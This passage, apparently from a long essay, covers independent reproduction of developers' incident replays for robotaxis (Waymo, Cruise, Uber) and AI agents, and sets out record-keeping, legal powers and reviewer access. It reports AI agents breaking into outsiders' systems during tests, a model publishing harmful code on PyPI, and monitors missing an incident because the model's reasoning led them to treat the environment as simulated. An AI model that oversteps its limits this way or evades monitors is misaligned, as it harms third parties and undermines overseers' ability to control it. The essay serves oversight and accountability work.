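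Miles can also be the wrong measure, because a robotaxi that drives all night in July adds thousands of miles without encountering a school bus. For this failure, an investigator should count encounters with stopped buses, as Cruise counted unprotected left turns after its 2022 crash.

### Why a new version restarts the count

Miles driven without incident are evidence about the software version in use at the time. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA's notice, but none of those miles could have revealed a fault that first appeared in the August 20 release. The rule about not holding up buses had been in the software all along and became dangerous only when engineers changed a separate part that predicts what other road users will do. A developer therefore can't assume that an old fix still works just because nobody has changed it.

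A company with a fleet the size of Waymo's that updates its software every few months could never collect enough clean miles on any single version. At two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet could have driven at most about 22 million miles between the August 20 release and its replacement on November 5, which is less than the shorter of the two required distances.

A developer can apply some of the evidence from the old version to the new one by showing that the two behave alike in the situations that matter. Replays are well suited to this. Before each release, engineers could run the new software on recordings of earlier encounters with school buses, including the many in which the car correctly stayed stopped. An open-loop replay would be enough, because the recording stays valid while the car is stopped, and engineers only need to see whether the new software decides to move. This check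 might have revealed the fault in August, before the release reached the fleet. Waymo did not say in its recall report whether it had run one.

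## Independent reproduction of a developer's replay

Outsiders could check Waymo's assurance about school buses because the buses had cameras that Waymo didn't control. They can't check a replay that way, since the developer usually owns the software, the log and the simulator. *Independent reproduction* means that people the developer doesn't control rerun the replay, with enough access that they could get a different answer. Most outside checks fall short of this and catch fewer errors.

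| What the outsider does | Errors this can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the developer's summary | Missing controls, contradictions, numbers that don't fit the physics | False figures, unreported runs |
| Inspects the recorded runs | Runs the developer misjudged, such as refusals counted as successes | Runs the developer left out, faults in the simulator |
| Chooses tests for the developer to run | A fix tuned to the incident, a convenient starting point | Misreported results, faults in the simulator |
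| Runs the developer's tools on site | Misreported results, the wrong software version | Faults built into the simulator or the log |
| Reruns the incident with their own tools | Faults in the developer's simulator | Faults in a log that both sides use |

A summary can be useful if it contains numbers. Uber's figures for the Tempe crash were enough to show that the car had room to stop, although readers had to trust that the figures were accurate.

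The record of a run shows what happened once, which may not be what usually happens. In 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to outsiders' systems during hacking tests. One of the models stopped its attack when it realized that its target was real. When Anthropic restarted that model from points in the transcript, it went on attacking in most runs, so the company thinks the original stop may have been luck. Someone who had only the transcript could reasonably have concluded that the model behaves well once it knows its target is real.

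An outsider who runs the developer's tools can discover this too, but any fault in those tools will also affect the outsider's results. Suppose the developer's simulator has a 10% chance of being wrong about whether the patched car stops, and an outsider's own simulator has the same chance, independently. The two will disagree 18% of the time, and someone will then have to find out why. When they agree, the chance that both are wrong is only about 1%. But if half of each simulator's 10% comes from errors in a log that both use, that chance rises to about 6%. A second simulator is a good check on the first, but an error in the log may show up only in a separate record, such as video from a bus.

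Järviniemi and colleagues' replay of the AISI incident came close to this standard. AISI had run the test itself, so the transcripts didn't have to come from Anthropic, and the researchers were able to reach a less flattering conclusion than the newer models' pass rate suggested.

### What the developer has to keep

| What to keep | What outsiders need it for |
|---|---|
| The original version, in working order | Checking that the replay reproduces the failure |
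| The patched version, exactly as tested | Checking that the version on the road is the one that passed |
| The logs, unedited | Starting the replay from the right conditions |
| The simulator and the record of its validation | Repeating the developer's result and judging its error |
| The random seeds, and the position in each random sequence | Repeating one particular run exactly |
| Every replay run, including failed, refused and abandoned ones | Seeing whether the developer reported only the good ones |

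For a language-model agent, "in working order" includes the harness, the standing instructions, the safety filters and the software that generates the replies. Williams and colleagues suspected that a difference in that software had caused most of their worst forecasts.

The original version of the system matters most because developers lose it easily and can't replace it. A developer has good reason to keep the patched version, which it is using, and an outsider can often build a substitute for the simulator. But a developer that fixes a dangerous fault normally overwrites the old software everywhere. After that, nobody can run a control replay of the incident or of new variants, or test whether a simpler fix would have worked.

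Storing the original model is easy. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one hard drive. Keeping it working is harder, because it may depend on chips and software that the company has since replaced. Someone must also have access to the stored copy. For example, OpenAI's encrypted research model from the Hugging Face intrusion may survive, but nobody can test it.

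Having to hand over logs can also improve the developer's own account. Anthropic first looked for incidents in about 141,000 transcripts and reported three. In August, while collecting transcripts to give to METR, it found the fourth incident in a set that its search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, disclosed the terms of their work on the Hugging Face intrusion in unusual detail. OpenAI invited the three investigators for two days at the end of July, then twice more in August after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models to analyze the transcripts. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not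 search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for the data they wanted.

The two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. The effectiveness of safeguards was out of scope, so Wijk and colleagues inspected records and did not reproduce any replay. They remarked in a footnote that the hacking classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. That supports OpenAI's claim a little, because they had studied the transcripts closely, but they didn't test it.

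OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed thirty word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators could tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important that they couldn't describe, and they said it had not, except where the report noted otherwise.

METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They admitted, as outside reviewers seldom do, that such considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process". They stand by their conclusions, and the admission makes them more credible, if anything. But it also shows that refusing payment doesn't make a reviewer independent. The investigators felt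 pressure because they needed developers to invite them back, even though METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy.

Their access also ended when they left the building. They later added an account of an agent that other agents had pressed to sacrifice its own task for an experiment, but they could not confirm that it had done so. Losing access would be a bigger problem for people checking a replay, because the first results usually raise questions that only more runs can answer.

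### The reviews that Cruise commissioned

Cruise chose both firms that reviewed its October 2023 crash. According to its announcement of their findings, Cruise retained the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the media, and hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical root cause. Koopman (2024), who used their findings to study the crash, describes them as a single file with two parts. The lawyers' part has 109 pages, largely about who knew what and who told whom, and Exponent's technical analysis has 86 pages, with redactions.

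According to Luu's notes on their report, the lawyers collected about 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, and reviewed Exponent's report. They interviewed no regulators, and they left the question of the cars' safety to people with engineering expertise. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the law firm's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise. The law firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes none of GM's.

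This doesn't make the findings wrong, and the lawyers published facts that embarrassed Cruise. But a client decides what to ask, and can leave out a test if it would rather not know the result. A root cause analysis explains why the original software pulled the car forward, and it doesn't have to include a test of the update. To support Cruise's claim that the updated car would have stayed where it was, someone would have had to run both the update and, as a control, the original software under the conditions of the crash.

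Regulators can at least obtain such reviews. In January 2024 a judge at the California Public Utilities Commission ordered Cruise to attach the lawyers' report to a motion to settle its case there. Cruise then told the commission that it had released the report publicly.

### Developers in the NTSB's investigations

The NTSB lets companies take part in an investigation as *parties* if their products or staff were involved and they can contribute technical knowledge. Parties supply engineers and data to groups led by NTSB staff, and at the end they may propose findings. The board writes its own analysis and determines the probable cause. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them, or release information about the investigation without permission. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal Autopilot crash in Mountain View, California, for publishing such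 information, although Tesla said it had withdrawn from the investigation itself.

Investigators need the developer's help because its engineers know the software best. This help had a drawback in Tempe, where the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division belonged to the group whose report described Uber's replay. The NTSB independently decided how much weight to give the result, but only after Uber had chosen and run the test.

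The NTSB's party system probably works better when the parties have opposing interests. Its investigation of the Austin school bus violations lists two parties, Waymo and the school district. The district has its own videos and will surely object if Waymo's account doesn't fit them. But it doesn't have Waymo's software, so it can dispute Waymo's account of what a car did but not its claims about what a patched car would have done.

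### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders might be able to test a chatbot without the developer's data by replaying public conversations. OpenAI tried this with WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT models. Williams and colleagues had three newer models each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehavior with those in real use. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they replayed OpenAI's own recent conversations. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, an error of 2.44 means an estimate of about 24 or 4, and an error of 1.75 means about 18 or 6.

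Outsiders could therefore tell a common problem from a rare one. But they would have trouble judging a fix, because halving a failure rate changes it by less than the average error. Some of that error may affect both versions equally and cancel out in a comparison. Even so, predictions based on the public chats correctly identified which of two models would do better only 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

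Public chats are much less useful for testing agents. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found that errors were about 37 times as large for the kinds of misbehavior most relevant to agents. They must have calculated that figure differently from their other averages, because they report an average error of a factor of 3.6 across all eight kinds of misalignment, and six of those eight are the ones relevant to agents. A few very large errors may account for the difference. The weakness is not surprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages.

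Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the model that graded the replies, the average error rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error roughly tripled for cases where a model conceals its uncertainty. A fix meant to stop a model from hiding something is therefore especially hard to check from outside.

OpenAI's own researchers ran these tests with the company's safety filters and grading rules, so outsiders might do worse. Outsiders also couldn't measure their own errors, because only OpenAI knows the true rates. They could use a public collection to look for a fix's side effects in ordinary chats, but the collection doesn't contain the incident, so they would need the incident's log to replay it.

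A developer can publish that log. In one of the four incidents that Anthropic assessed, its model Mythos 5 published harmful code on PyPI, a public site where programmers get add-on software for the Python language, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic released the transcript so that others could build on its analysis. Anyone can now run their own monitor on it, and the recording stays valid up to the first alarm. They could also test Anthropic's finding that its new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed this incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A developer that reports such a failure deserves more trust when it reports that its live monitors reliably catch the same behavior, though outsiders can't check that result unless they have those monitors.

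### What the law requires

None of the main laws requires an independent rerun of a developer's replay. Some give officials enough power to ask for one, or protect part of what a rerun would need.

After a serious incident with a high-risk system, Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act requires the provider to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not carry out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The investigation includes corrective action under the article, so the ban probably covers a fix as well. But once the provider has informed the authorities, it doesn't need their permission to change the system, and the article doesn't require it to keep a copy of the original version.

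The EU AI Act may not apply to incidents during testing. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the intrusion probably falls outside the act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Article 55(1)(c), which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, applies to models already on the market. Küsters contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators also cover test flights.

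The argument is strong for OpenAI's unreleased research model but weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that made up about 5% of the agents. If Sol was already on the European market in July, OpenAI may have had to report its part in the attack. Article 2(8) also doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, although that phrase refers to planned trials and OpenAI never intended its agents to reach the internet. Küsters wants the European Commission to clarify how companies should report such cases.

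The Commission has one power that comes close to what a rerun needs. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code. It may do this to check compliance when documents aren't enough, or to investigate risks on a European scale, but it isn't required to do so after an incident.

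In the United States, the NTSB can enter an accident site, inspect related records and equipment, and issue subpoenas. NHTSA can demand documents and make a manufacturer answer questions under oath. These powers work well for things that already exist, such as a log or an old software version, but someone has to run a new replay, and neither agency is required to ask for one. NHTSA could presumably ask a manufacturer for the results of specified runs, in which case the agency would choose the tests and the developer would carry them out.

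The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles. Their purpose, much like the NTSB's, is to reduce future risk, not to assign blame. The act gives them powers to enter premises, obtain information, and take away and test evidence. They could use these powers to set up a rerun, but the act doesn't require them to.

A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, within 24 hours. The 15-day report must include the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies, but the developer doesn't have to supply logs, preserve the model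 or show that a fix works. The law also defines critical safety incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts only if it subverts the developer's controls, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face intrusion meets that description.

### Secrets, safety and cost

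Developers have reasons for keeping outsiders away from their systems, and some of the reasons are good.

One objection to outside reproduction is that it could expose trade secrets. That is a reason to control what reviewers take away and publish, but a poor reason for refusing to let them run a test. A simulator or a frontier model can be very expensive to build, and a competitor could learn from either. But an outsider can run a model without copying it, and a competitor would gain little from the result that matters, such as "the original failed in 40 of 50 runs and the patched version in one".

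Privacy is harder to protect, because a crash recording may show an injured person and an agent's log may contain a customer's messages. Removing those details can invalidate the replay, so the reviewers have to work with the originals under the same confidentiality duties as the developer's staff.

Security is the best objection to independent reproduction when the system is an AI model that has just broken into another company. Another copy of the model is another chance for theft. If each site that holds it has a 1% chance of losing it each year, a second site roughly doubles the risk. A control replay also requires running the dangerous version again, in an environment it can't escape. These dangers may justify a delay of weeks or months, and they favor a rerun on the developer's premises, but the developer's claim is no better supported in the meantime.

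Outside checks also cost money. Spending $400,000 on computing to investigate a chatbot that gave somebody a wrong refund would make no sense. But suppose a rerun at that price has a 5% chance of exposing a false claim. It would be worth the money if acting on the false claim would do at least $8 million of harm. A single death would exceed that threshold, since the US Department of Transportation values preventing one at more than $13 million.

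Urgent repairs need not prevent an independent rerun. Nobody should leave a dangerous car on the road to preserve evidence, but a company can copy the old software before installing the new version, and the rerun can follow weeks later. If a regulator lets the cars return before then on the developer's word, it should be ready to withdraw that permission if the rerun doesn't confirm the developer's result.

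These objections have to be weighed against the fact that the developer benefits from a particular answer and controls everything needed to check it. Even an honest engineer who stops looking for errors once the replay passes will report too many successes, and nobody outside can tell. Later incidents may reveal that a fix doesn't work in general, but for rare failures that can take years. Nobody has counted how often outsiders who rerun such replays confirm the developer's claim, so an investigator has no track record to rely on.

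### On-site access, sealed copies and registered plans

Anthropic has gone furthest in letting outsiders work inside the company. Its agreement with METR on the four hacking incidents gives METR eight weeks, with the option of more, and lets employees share confidential information. In October it extended similar access to METR's wider risk assessments. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

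These terms are much better than earlier ones. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from a single internal document, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, though it cut nothing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out what independence should mean, including that evaluators hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition more easily than the operational one, since it needs the company's continued cooperation to do this work.

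Reviewers with better access may still be unable to show readers the evidence they saw. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

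In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that this kind of trust is a poor basis for safety standards. She says there are no settled methods yet for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so outsiders can't verify a company's claims as an auditor would. Cotra was one of the investigators at OpenAI, though she was writing for herself. Her objection applies less to a replay, which tests something narrower. A reviewer can publish how many times each version ran, how often it failed, and what counted as a failure. An agreement for an outside rerun should bar the developer from redacting those numbers.

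Reviewers can protect the rest of the confidential information. METR (2026) describes sorting information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted levels, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. If reviewers can't repeat every run, they can pick some at random. Suppose a developer misreported 15 of 300 runs. Reviewers who exactly repeat 59 randomly chosen runs have a better than 95% chance of finding at least one that doesn't match.

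If the rerun has to wait, the developer could calculate a hash, or short fingerprint, of the original version and of the logs soon after the incident and send the hashes to a regulator. The hashes reveal nothing about the contents, but anyone who later receives the files can use them to check that the files haven't changed. A hash can't prove that the files were genuine when the developer hashed them. To check that, reviewers need to compare a control replay with a record the developer didn't make. The developer could also guard against loss by giving an encrypted copy of the files to one outside body and the key to another, so that a thief would have to steal from both to read them.

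A replay plan written in advance is more convincing to outsiders if the developer registers it with someone else. Even then, the developer can run the replay privately first and register whatever worked. Reviewers can prevent this by choosing the variants and random seeds only after the developer has submitted a hash of the patched version. The developer can still rehearse the original incident beforehand, but it can't tune the fix to the reviewers' variants and seeds.
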